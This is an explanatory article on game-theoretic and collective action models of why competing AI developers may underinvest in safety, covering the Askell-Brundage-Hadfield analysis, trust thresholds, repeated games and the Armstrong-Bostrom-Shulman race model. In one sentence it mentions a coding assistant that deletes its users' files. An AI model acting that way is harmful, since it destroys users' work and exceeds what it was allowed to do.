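# Collective action models of responsible development among competing AI firms

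## Why is AI safety described as a collective action problem?

In a collective action problem, every member of a group would do better if all cooperated, but each has reason not to. Social scientists use the idea to explain pollution, overfishing and price wars. Since 2013 researchers have applied it to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They argue that each company may want the whole industry to be more careful but may still gain by being less careful than its rivals.

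A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026 the main ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok) and Meta. DeepSeek is their best-known Chinese rival. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI soon voiced support. One obstacle, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is that a firm may expect its competitors to keep going at full speed while it holds back.

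### What safety costs a developer

Safety investment is the money, computing power or staff that a developer uses, or the delay it accepts, to lower the risk of harm from its systems. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, gives the fullest early account of why developers might spend too little on it. It lists expenses such as collecting and checking data, testing systems, studying social effects before release, and technical research to make a system reliable. All of this takes people and machines that could otherwise build a more capable system sooner.

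Developing AI responsibly can make a product perform less well. A self-driving car with a speed cap, for example, is safer but slower. A company also gives up revenue if it declines to build a certain kind of facial recognition because the technology could undermine civil liberties.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend). Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. By that reckoning, six weeks is a large part of any lead a developer is likely to have.

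### Pollution, equilibrium and public goods

Suppose ten factories draw water from the same river and discharge waste into it. A filter costs a factory 10 a year. Without one, its waste costs each of the ten factories 3 a year in cleaning the water they use, or 30 in all. All ten prefer that everybody filters, because each then pays 10 instead of the 30 it loses when nobody does. But a factory that installs a filter on its own pays 10 and saves itself only 3, while the other nine save a total of 27 without paying anything.

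So nobody filters, and that outcome is stable because a single factory that switched would lose 37 instead of 30. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome. In this one, every factory loses three times as much as it would if they all filtered.

The clean river is a public good. It benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so everyone is tempted to let others pay. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) explains that two properties of a good matter here. A good is excludable if its provider can restrict it to particular users, and rivalrous if using it leaves less for others. Private and group interests are easiest to align when a good is excludable and not rivalrous, but the factories cannot exclude anyone from the river.

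An AI developer pays the full cost of its safety investment, but some of the benefit goes to its competitors. When Anthropic registered to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring reputational damage, public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, even if its own models did no harm, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). A developer that prevents such an incident therefore protects its competitors too.

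Askell and colleagues put low AI safety in the same class as pollution, which harms both the factories and the town downstream, provided that safety falls below both what is best for society and what the developers themselves would prefer. Not every collective action problem deserves a solution. In a price war, all the sellers would earn more if none of them cut prices, but customers gain from the lower prices, and antitrust law exists partly to stop sellers from agreeing to keep prices up.

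In the river example, a factory saves money by not filtering, whatever the other nine do. Askell and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires only that each firm thinks defecting is in its interest given what it expects the others to do. This includes a developer that would gladly be careful if it trusted its rivals to be careful too, and trust is one of five factors that they think make cooperation more likely. Firms cooperate, in this usage, when they keep safety investment at an agreed or acceptable level, though they still compete on everything else, and they defect when they fall below that level to move faster.

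### Why the usual rewards for safety are weaker in AI

The 2019 argument begins with the ordinary case, in which safety is profitable. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives the example of a car without working brakes, which people would not pay much for. Customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, injured people sue, and regulators fine the maker or keep the product off the market. If markets worked well and everyone knew exactly how much harm to expect, firms would spend the socially best amount on safety for profit alone. Askell and colleagues find each of these pressures weaker in AI.

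Customers cannot reward a firm for safety they are unable to assess. An airline passenger cannot judge aviation software, and a buyer of a complex AI model is in much the same position, except that even specialists struggle to explain why a neural network produced a given output. Learning from accidents works for small, frequent failures but very badly for a catastrophic or irreversible one. The developer may be poorly informed too, and a firm that is wrongly confident in its system will unintentionally spend too little on safety.

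Liability law has trouble with harm that is spread thinly or falls on outsiders. A faulty brake endangers pedestrians as well as the driver, but a court can usually trace the injury to the car. It is much harder to hold one company responsible when people come to trust online sources less, and future generations cannot sue at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem with intimate imagery that AI systems generate without the subject's consent, which harms the victim in ways the product's price doesn't reflect.

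Some losses are also too large for the firm to pay. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion. But the company can lose at most its $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion, and a purely financial calculation leaves out nine tenths of the expected harm. Insurance could in principle put a price on the rest, but CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic conceding to investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

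Regulation could make up for weak markets and weak courts, but regulators know as little as everyone else about how risky a given system is. Rules can be too strict as easily as too lax, and companies can move to another country. In 2019 there was also little AI-specific law. That point is now dated, though perhaps less than one would expect. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, only a voluntary accord that the developers had signed at the White House.

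Fast progress makes all this worse. Askell and colleagues imagine a company that suddenly has tools for cyberattack and defence more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. The company could gain much of the value of that lead without satisfying customers, and a lawsuit would come too late to matter.

Market incentives for safety are weaker for some harms than for others, however. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should induce considerable safety spending for many types of accident, but that firms neglect research on potential catastrophic risks. This seems right, since a coding assistant that deletes its users' files will soon lose those users. The case for market failure is much stronger for rare and enormous harms, and for harms to people who never bought the product.

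### What competition adds

None of this depends on competition, since a developer certain of finishing first would still invest in safety up to the point where customers, courts and regulators stopped making it worthwhile. The next step is to add competitors and assume that finishing first is worth more than finishing second, and second more than third.

Developers tend to spend each dollar where it earns the most. Suppose a developer's last $1 million of testing saves it $1.2 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Without rivals, it spends the million on testing. With a rival close behind, spending the million on speed might be worth $1.5 million in better odds of coming first, so the developer does that instead. This lowers the rival's odds, giving the rival a reason to cut its own testing to win them back. Both end up with roughly the odds they started with, but with more dangerous systems.

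Askell and colleagues, following earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, call this a race to the bottom. In the extreme, it continues until winning is barely worthwhile, even counting every advantage of being first. Researchers use formal race models to work out how far firms would cut safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism.

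Even a developer without competitors spends less on safety than society would want, because strangers bear much of the harm. Competition pushes spending lower still, below what the developers would choose if they could choose together. An agreement among them can correct the shortfall caused by competition, but it gives them no reason to care about harms that none of them would pay for, so the public still needs law to address those harms.

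### Why drug companies do not race to the bottom

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they generally do not compete by skipping safety tests. If rivalry erodes safety in AI, it should erode safety in the drug industry too.

Askell and colleagues favour the explanation that firms in older industries bear more of the cost of their safety failures. Regulation, self-regulation, liability and customers' choices together raise the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept. Drug makers can still race to market, but a company that skips its trials has no approved medicine to sell. A minimum standard also protects careful firms. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a European directive that required electronics manufacturers to switch to lead-free solder. A manufacturer that kept using lead could not sell in the EU, so its refusal did little harm to those that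 complied.

On this account, drug and AI firms may have much the same motives but are surrounded by different institutions. The authors consider this the most plausible explanation but do not test it. In a footnote, they allow that building a strong lead may be a poor strategy in technology races, or that some unidentified factor makes racing at the expense of safety unattractive, in which case the same factor might protect AI. Similar worries about nanotechnology in food, another young field, fit their preferred explanation.

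The drug industry's minimum safety standards would be hard to copy for AI. Medicines go through trials with agreed measures of harm, but Askell and colleagues expected little consensus on whether a particular AI system was unsafe, and a regulator cannot easily enforce a standard when nobody knows how to measure compliance.

### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on at least a moderate first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting benefit from being the first to develop or sell something. The first company may keep its methods secret or patent them. It may also acquire customers who find it hard to switch, or get to scarce chips, data and researchers before others do. Firms face the same temptation even if the race has no end and they compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as long as there are several of them and none has an entrenched lead.

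Latecomers also have advantages. They can borrow from the leader's research, watch what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. Some scholars hold that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios. If being first brings little benefit, firms have little reason to rush, and a race to the bottom becomes less likely. Safety would then return to whatever level customers, courts and regulators support, which may still be too low.

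*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* infers significant first-mover dynamics from how hard the companies compete and how much they spend on research. Heavy spending shows only that developers believe being first matters, and they may be wrong. But the belief is enough for this argument, because a company that expects to lose by coming second will hurry even if it is mistaken.

The argument also assumes that developers would prefer a safer industry, as their leaders say they would. On 30 November 2026 Amodei asked for legislation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford and startups cannot. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence than public statements because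 it required more sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, but still accepts that something changed, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

A developer's concern for the world can also make it rush, if it expects the winner to shape humanity's future and distrusts the other contenders. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They regard this as close to a worst case because other motives "will rarely push against" responsible development, but that assumption now looks too hopeful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for a slowdown but also insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

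If developers do not want a safer industry, they have no collective action problem with one another, because low safety is the outcome they prefer. More trust between them would change nothing for the public, and any improvement would have to come from legislators, courts or customers. There is also no collective action problem if careful development is each company's best choice whatever its rivals do, since nobody then needs an agreement. Askell and colleagues caution, however, that this situation can look much like a collective action problem.

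## Which game are AI firms playing?

Two developers need reassurance if each would be careful once it was sure the other would be too. If each would cut corners even against a careful rival, reassurance is useless, and the payoff from cutting corners has to change. Both situations are collective action problems, so calling them that isn't enough to identify the remedy. Game theorists distinguish them by writing down what each firm gets from every combination of choices.

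### Four payoffs

Suppose two firms each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Askell and colleagues use the letters *a* to *d* for a firm's payoff in each of the four possible outcomes.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm cooperates** | *a* | *b* |
| **Firm defects** | *c* | *d* |

A payoff covers everything the firm cares about, including revenue, reputation, lawsuits and its share of any disaster. Comparing *a* with *c* shows whether the firm would exploit a careful rival, and comparing *b* with *d* shows whether it would stay careful against a reckless one.

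| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to a cooperating rival | Best reply to a defecting rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | *c* > *a* > *d* > *b* | Defect | Defect |
| Assurance game | *a* > *c* ≥ *d* > *b* | Cooperate | Defect |
| Chicken | *c* > *a* > *b* > *d* | Defect | Cooperate |
| Deadlock | *c* > *d* > *a* > *b* | Defect | Defect |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects held in separate cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent. Similarly, a developer that spends a month on testing loses customers whether or not its rival tests too. Both developers therefore skip the testing and get *d*, although both would prefer *a*. Neither needs to know anything about the other's payoffs to decide this.

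In an assurance game, a developer is happy to test as long as its rival does, perhaps because a few months' lead isn't worth the extra chance of a disaster. But it won't test if its rival skips testing and pulls ahead. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect, and which one the firms reach depends on what they expect of each other. The game is also called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

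In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. AI firms would be playing it if one careless developer were tolerable but two were likely to cause a catastrophe. Each firm would then try to be the careless one and leave the caution to its rival. In a deadlock, the firms would rather both race than both hold back, so there is no collective action problem between them. In the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round on its own is a deadlock, but risk builds up over the rounds and makes the whole race a dilemma.

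*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. These pairings are a sensible first guess, but they do not settle which game developers are in, because developers are racing and deciding whether to adopt safe practices at the same time.

Rivals may also have different payoffs. If one developer has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and the other those of an assurance game, the first will defect whatever the second does. If the second knows this, its best reply is to defect too, and the outcome is the same as between two reckless firms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the name "common knowledge PD" for this case. Observers may then be unable to tell from a developer's actions whether it sincerely wants a careful industry.

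### How the size of the risk changes the game

The same two firms can move from one game to another as their beliefs about danger change. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, shows this with a model in which two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. If neither builds it, nothing changes and both get zero. The first side to build it wins if it can control it, but if it loses control, the result is a disaster for both. If both try to build it, each has an even chance of being first.

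Suppose that each side's payoff is 10 for winning, −10 for losing to the other side, and −90 for disaster. With a 5% chance of losing control, a side that builds alone expects 95% of 10 minus 5% of 90, or 5, which is more than the zero it gets if neither builds. The side that held back expects −14. If both build, each expects −4.5. The order is 5, 0, −4.5, −14, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% chance of losing control, a side that builds alone expects −10, each side expects −18 if both build, and a side that holds back alone expects −26. Each side now does best if neither builds, and the game is an assurance game.

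The switch comes where the gain from winning balances the risk. If disaster is *k* times as bad as winning is good, this happens at a probability of 1/(1 + *k*), which is 10% for *k* = 9 and 1% for *k* = 99. The essay concludes that an agreement not to build is feasible, in the game-theoretic sense, at much lower estimates of risk than people usually suppose. A reader objects in a comment that winning could be as good as disaster is bad, or better, since the winner might control vast resources or live far longer. The switch would then come at 50% or higher.

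The essay also assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. That may be true for hostile states, but a company that comes second to another American developer probably ends up with a smaller business rather than being dominated. If losing instead has a payoff of zero, the numbers above imply a deadlock when firms put the risk below about 5%, a prisoner's dilemma between 5% and 10%, and an assurance game above 10%. The essay notes that deadlock appears at low risk when losing is the milder result.

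In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study rivalry between countries. They find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs of the technology exceed the advantage of getting it first, though the countries may still race.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma in which *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 3, 0, 4 and 2. They argue that a mutual race is more dangerous than its supporters admit, which lowers *d* to 1, and that winning brings less power than supporters expect, which lowers *c* to 3. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it still does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one. A country with those payoffs would therefore have to be certain that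 its rival would show restraint for restraint to be as good as racing.

### The five factors and the trust threshold

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that they think favour cooperation. Four correspond to the four payoffs, and the fifth, trust, is the probability *p* that a firm assigns to its rival cooperating.

- High trust: *p* is higher.
- Shared upside: *a* is higher, so that firms gain more if all cooperate.
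- Low exposure: *b* is higher, so that a firm loses less if it cooperates alone.
- Low advantage: *c* is lower, so that a firm gains less by defecting alone.
- Shared downside: *d* is lower, so that firms suffer more if all defect.

"Shared downside" means that a firm has more reason to cooperate when it expects a worse outcome if everyone defects. Outside institutions can also change these payoffs. In the paper's analysis, customers who pay more for safe products raise *a* and *b*, and fines and lawsuits lower *c* and *d*.

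A firm that cooperates gets *a* with probability *p* and *b* otherwise. If it defects, it gets *c* with probability *p* and *d* otherwise. Askell and colleagues take cooperation to be rational when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Moving the terms around gives *p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*). The left side is what the firm gains by cooperating with a cooperator, weighted by how likely that is, and the right side is what it loses by cooperating with a defector. In an assurance game both differences are positive, so cooperation pays when

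*p* > (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

The expression on the right is the trust threshold. (A neighbouring footnote in the paper appears to swap *b* and *c* for the first firm. The inequality gives the correct directions.)

In an assurance game with *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2, a firm that cooperates instead of defecting gains 1 if its rival cooperates and loses 2 if its rival defects. The threshold probability of the rival cooperating is therefore 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. A firm that puts this probability at 60% will defect. If its rival reasons the same way, both get 2 instead of 4, although neither wanted to take advantage of the other.

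Changing any single payoff by one point in favour of cooperation lowers the threshold to one half. Raising *a* to 5 or lowering *c* to 2 makes the gain and the loss both 2, while raising *b* to 1 or lowering *d* to 1 makes them both 1. At 60% trust, any of these changes would be enough for both firms to cooperate.

Larger changes in *a* and *b* have different effects on the threshold. Raising *a* by two points lowers it to 40%, and no increase in *a* can bring it to zero. Raising *b* by two points brings it to zero, because a firm that cooperates alone is then no worse off than one that joins in the defection. If careful firms can be completely protected from being overtaken, they do not need to trust other firms to cooperate.

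Trust and payoffs also affect each other. A developer that sees its rival's payoffs shift in favour of cooperation has reason to trust the rival more. This makes the developer more willing to cooperate, which gives the rival reason to trust it in return. Distrust can spread in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore think that openness about plans and conduct matters a great deal. They also count exposure as low when a firm thinks its rival is unlikely to defect, but the inequality already includes that likelihood as *p*, and it is clearer to count it once.

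### More than one rival

The more rivals a developer has, the surer it must be of each one. Suppose there are five frontier developers with the payoffs in the example, and that restraint pays only if all five hold back, since a single defector would take the lead and impose the risk on everyone. Each developer must then be at least two thirds sure that all four rivals will hold back. If the rivals decide independently, it must be about 90% sure of each, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. If it is only two thirds sure of each, the chance that all four hold back is about 20%.

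The one-point improvement that helped two firms so much does little for five. It lowers the joint threshold to one half, but the developer must still be 84% confident that each rival will cooperate.

Both assumptions behind these figures are strong. Rival developers watch each other closely and react to the same news, so their decisions are unlikely to be independent. If three of the four rivals copied the fourth, a developer would need only two-thirds confidence that the fourth would cooperate. One defector also does not always ruin the outcome, particularly if it is well behind the rest.

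### Why trust cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, *c* is larger than *a*, so a firm does worse by cooperating even if its rival cooperates. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first set of payoffs (3, 0, 4 and 2), a firm certain that its rival will cooperate gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If it is certain that its rival will defect, it gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Greater trust reduces the loss from cooperating from 2 to 1 but never removes it. The formula for the threshold gives 2/(−1 + 2), or 200%, and no probability can be that high.

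More trust can do harm in a game of chicken. For example, a firm might get 3 if both firms cooperate, 2 if only it cooperates, 4 if only its rival does, and 0 if neither does. With these payoffs, the firm does best to cooperate only if it thinks its rival's chance of cooperating is below two thirds. Above that, it expects the rival to be careful enough for both of them and cuts its own safety investment. Askell and colleagues make an exception for games of this type in footnotes to their claims about trust.

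De Neufville argues that collective action is generally easier when individual and group interests converge. According to Askell and colleagues, any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. Changing the payoffs is therefore the safer remedy if nobody is sure which game the developers are in. Meetings, pledges and published safety plans may be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they help only if they also make defection less profitable.

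### What repeated play changes

Developers release model after model, so each can respond to what the others did last time. Suppose two firms play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both earn 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, but if only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. After every round there is an 80% chance of another, which makes five rounds on average. Each firm plans either to always defect or to cooperate until its rival defects and then defect for good.

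Two conditional cooperators each expect 3 a round for an average of five rounds, or 15. A firm that always defects against a conditional cooperator expects 4 in the first round and 2 a round for an average of four more, or 12. The cooperator gets nothing in the first round and 2 a round afterwards, or 8. Two firms that always defect expect 10 each. The payoffs for the whole contest are *a* = 15, *b* = 8, *c* = 12 and *d* = 10, which make it an assurance game with a trust threshold of 40%.

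Repeating the game doesn't change the payoffs within a round, but a firm that defects now loses the other's cooperation later. Askell and colleagues explain in general terms how the promise of reciprocity makes mutual cooperation more valuable, and how the threat of retaliation makes defecting while the other cooperates less valuable. They therefore think that analysing a single round makes the problem look worse than it is.

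With these payoffs, however, the chance of another round must be above one half, or the contest is still a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress in AI could make responsible development more like a one-shot game. A developer that believes its next model will settle the race has no reason to fear retaliation afterwards, so cooperation can break down even after it has worked for years.

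Repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium. A firm that expects its rival always to defect gets 10 by defecting and 8 by trying to cooperate. The dynamic model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also has a racing equilibrium, even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

A firm's own conduct matters more in repeated play because it influences what the rival does next. The relevant kind of trust is then how much more likely the rival is to cooperate if the firm does than if it does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on this when they argue that a country that races may persuade its opponent that racing is unavoidable. The conditional plan in the example is very harsh, since one misread signal ends cooperation permanently. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can keep a mistake from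 starting a cycle of distrust.

### Safety as a public good with a threshold

In the river example every filter did some good, but many joint efforts fail completely unless enough people take part. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models voluntary AI ethics guidelines this way. Group members start with equal endowments. A cooperator gives up a fixed share to follow the guideline, and a defector gives up nothing. If enough members cooperate, everyone keeps what they have left. If not, there is some perceived risk that everyone, including the cooperators, loses part of their endowment.

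In a simple example, a group of five succeeds at a joint effort if at least three members cooperate. Each member has an endowment of 1, cooperating costs 0.1, and failure brings a 50% risk of losing everything. If the effort succeeds, a defector keeps 1 and a cooperator keeps 0.9. If it fails, their expected payoffs are 0.5 and 0.4. Defectors always do better than cooperators in the same group. But a member who knows that exactly two others are cooperating can raise its own payoff from 0.5 to 0.9 by joining them. If any other number are cooperating, joining lowers its payoff by 0.1, because the effort will succeed or fail regardless.

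The group therefore resembles an assurance game when it is well short of the threshold and a game of chicken when it is close to it, because each member then hopes that someone else will be the third to cooperate. If all five had to cooperate, no member could rely on the others to fill the gap, and the group would be in an assurance game like that of the five developers.

LaCroix and Mohseni simulate a population of 100, divided at random into groups, in which people tend to copy those who do better instead of working all this out. A person compares their payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model and switches to the role model's strategy with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(λ(own payoff − role model's payoff))). λ, which they set at 5, measures how strongly people respond to the difference. If the role model is ahead by 0.1, the chance of switching is about 62%. People also occasionally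 change strategy at random.

Depending on the model's settings, the population ends up almost entirely defecting or almost entirely cooperating, or it has two stable states: general defection, and a mix of cooperators and defectors. When there are two stable states, the population may spend most of its time in either one, so cooperation can be stable but rare. A low cost of cooperating, a small group, a low threshold, and a high product of perceived risk and perceived loss all favour cooperation. Because only the product of risk and loss matters, people respond the same way to an unlikely catastrophe and a likely minor loss if the expected loss is equal.

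Group size has a large effect on cooperation. A group of one succeeds or fails by its only member's choice, but in a very large group one person's choice hardly changes the odds of success, and a defector still avoids the burden of cooperating. LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that guidelines should target small groups, be voluntary and cover one demand at a time.

These results are mixed for frontier developers. Their small number helps, but if one defector can endanger everybody, all of them must cooperate, which is the highest possible threshold. The model also omits the main temptation in a race, because a defector avoids the burden of compliance but never gains a lead over the others. Its members are individual researchers within laboratories or university departments, and it assumes that those who say they will cooperate do so. The model therefore probably makes cooperation among rival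 companies look easier than it is. LaCroix and Mohseni offer their conclusions as tentative hypotheses to combine with evidence.

### What counts as defecting

All these games give a firm two choices, but a real developer can test a model for two days, two weeks or two months. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and say it would be better to ask how far firms cooperate than whether they do. Partial cooperation may also be easier to reach. A developer that would never match a rival's six-month delay may well match a two-week delay, because it risks much less if the rival breaks its word.

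They also concede that a firm may defect unintentionally, for example through overconfidence. Its rivals see only its low spending, and if they respond by cutting their own, the result is the same as if the firm had defected on purpose.

Even when a firm has a clear intention, others may find it hard to read. Askell and colleagues point out that when an agreement is vague, there may be no clear line between keeping and breaking it that other firms can respond to. The conditional plan that turned the repeated prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game depends on such a line, because a firm cannot punish a defection it does not recognise. Restraint is just as hard to reward when rivals cannot verify it, as with Anthropic's six-week delay.

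## Why does a close race lower safety?

How much safety a firm gives up for speed depends partly on how close its rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the first formal model of this choice, and many later papers extend or correct it.

### Capability, safety and enmity

Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, a disaster hits every team.

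The model subtracts safety from a team's score, so complete safety lowers the score as much as losing one unit of capability would. If complete safety would take ten months, a team with a capability lead of 0.2 is two months ahead.

A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which makes a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

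A company that would lose nearly all its customers to the winner has high enmity, even if it feels no hostility toward the winner. The disaster can also be less severe than the end of humanity. Bova and colleagues note that an accident leading to a complete ban on the technology would fit the model, since every firm would lose the prize.

### How the gap limits the winner's safety

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ. That is then the follower's chance of success, and so its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking does not pay as long as

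*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.1. The follower would prefer that almost 10% chance of success to the leader's victory, which is worth nothing to it. With an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. The follower would have to go below 0.2 to win, which would give it less than the 0.2 (half of 0.4) it expects from letting the leader win.

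The leader's room for precautions comes mostly from its lead. At an enmity of 1 it comes entirely from the lead, and the leader's safety level equals the gap between it and the next firm. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which is a small gap if thorough safety work takes a year.

The leader wins whether both teams cut corners or both choose complete safety. At an enmity of 0.5, complete safety would leave both better off, with payoffs of 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower instead of 0.4 and 0.2. But it is not an equilibrium, because the follower could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. At an enmity of 1, the follower would get nothing with or without an agreement to choose complete safety, so it has no reason to want one.

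### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare this public-information case with two others. In the no-information case, teams don't know even their own capabilities. The researchers thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

With *n* teams, a team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *es* to the team. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, lowering safety only makes its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/µ = 1/*n*, so every team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*) or 1, whichever is lower.

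In the private-information case, each team knows only its own capability *x* and chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams are careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take more risk to improve their chances.

The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| µ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
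|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nothing about their positions, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win them the race or only spoil a victory they would have had anyway.

Public information is riskier than private in the last two rows. When capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team usually wins only if all the others are weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the second team is close behind, and two strong teams can be close as easily as two weak ones. As µ grows, the risk under private information eventually falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ, but under public information it falls only in proportion to 1/µ.

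In the second row, however, public information is safer by 14 percentage points. The paper's abstract claims that danger increases the more teams know about each other, but its formulas don't support this in every case. The body of the paper notes the exception, which occurs when µ and enmity are both low. The result also covers only information about capability, so it gives firms no reason to hide their safety work.

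### More teams, and skill against risk-taking

Adding teams increases the risk both with no information and with public information. When µ is 2 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60% with no information and from 42% to 67% with public information.

In the private case, the same change can raise or lower the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, it raises the risk from 56% to 72% if µ is 1, but lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0% if µ is 4. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. Armstrong and colleagues still favour encouraging teams to merge. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could not work out each other's capabilities.

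µ can be read as the importance of skill compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, a team gains little advantage by skimping on safety, and when µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. A higher µ lowers the risk in all three cases, but this is partly because it also tends to widen the gap between teams.

The technology largely determines µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, but *Racing to the Precipice* suggests favouring lines of research in which taking risks brings little reward. It describes enmity as easier to change, through shared discoveries, joint projects or common aims. Bova and colleagues show that a promise to share the winner's profits would work in the same way.

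### When the better team can lose

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, however small the difference. That is hard to believe of research, where luck matters. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same payoffs but make the winner uncertain. Their two competitors are states racing for a dangerous military technology. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and its probability of winning is

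1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × its lead in performance)).

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins half the time if *m* is 0, about 77% of the time if *m* is 6, and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. The 2013 model is the limit as *m* goes to infinity.

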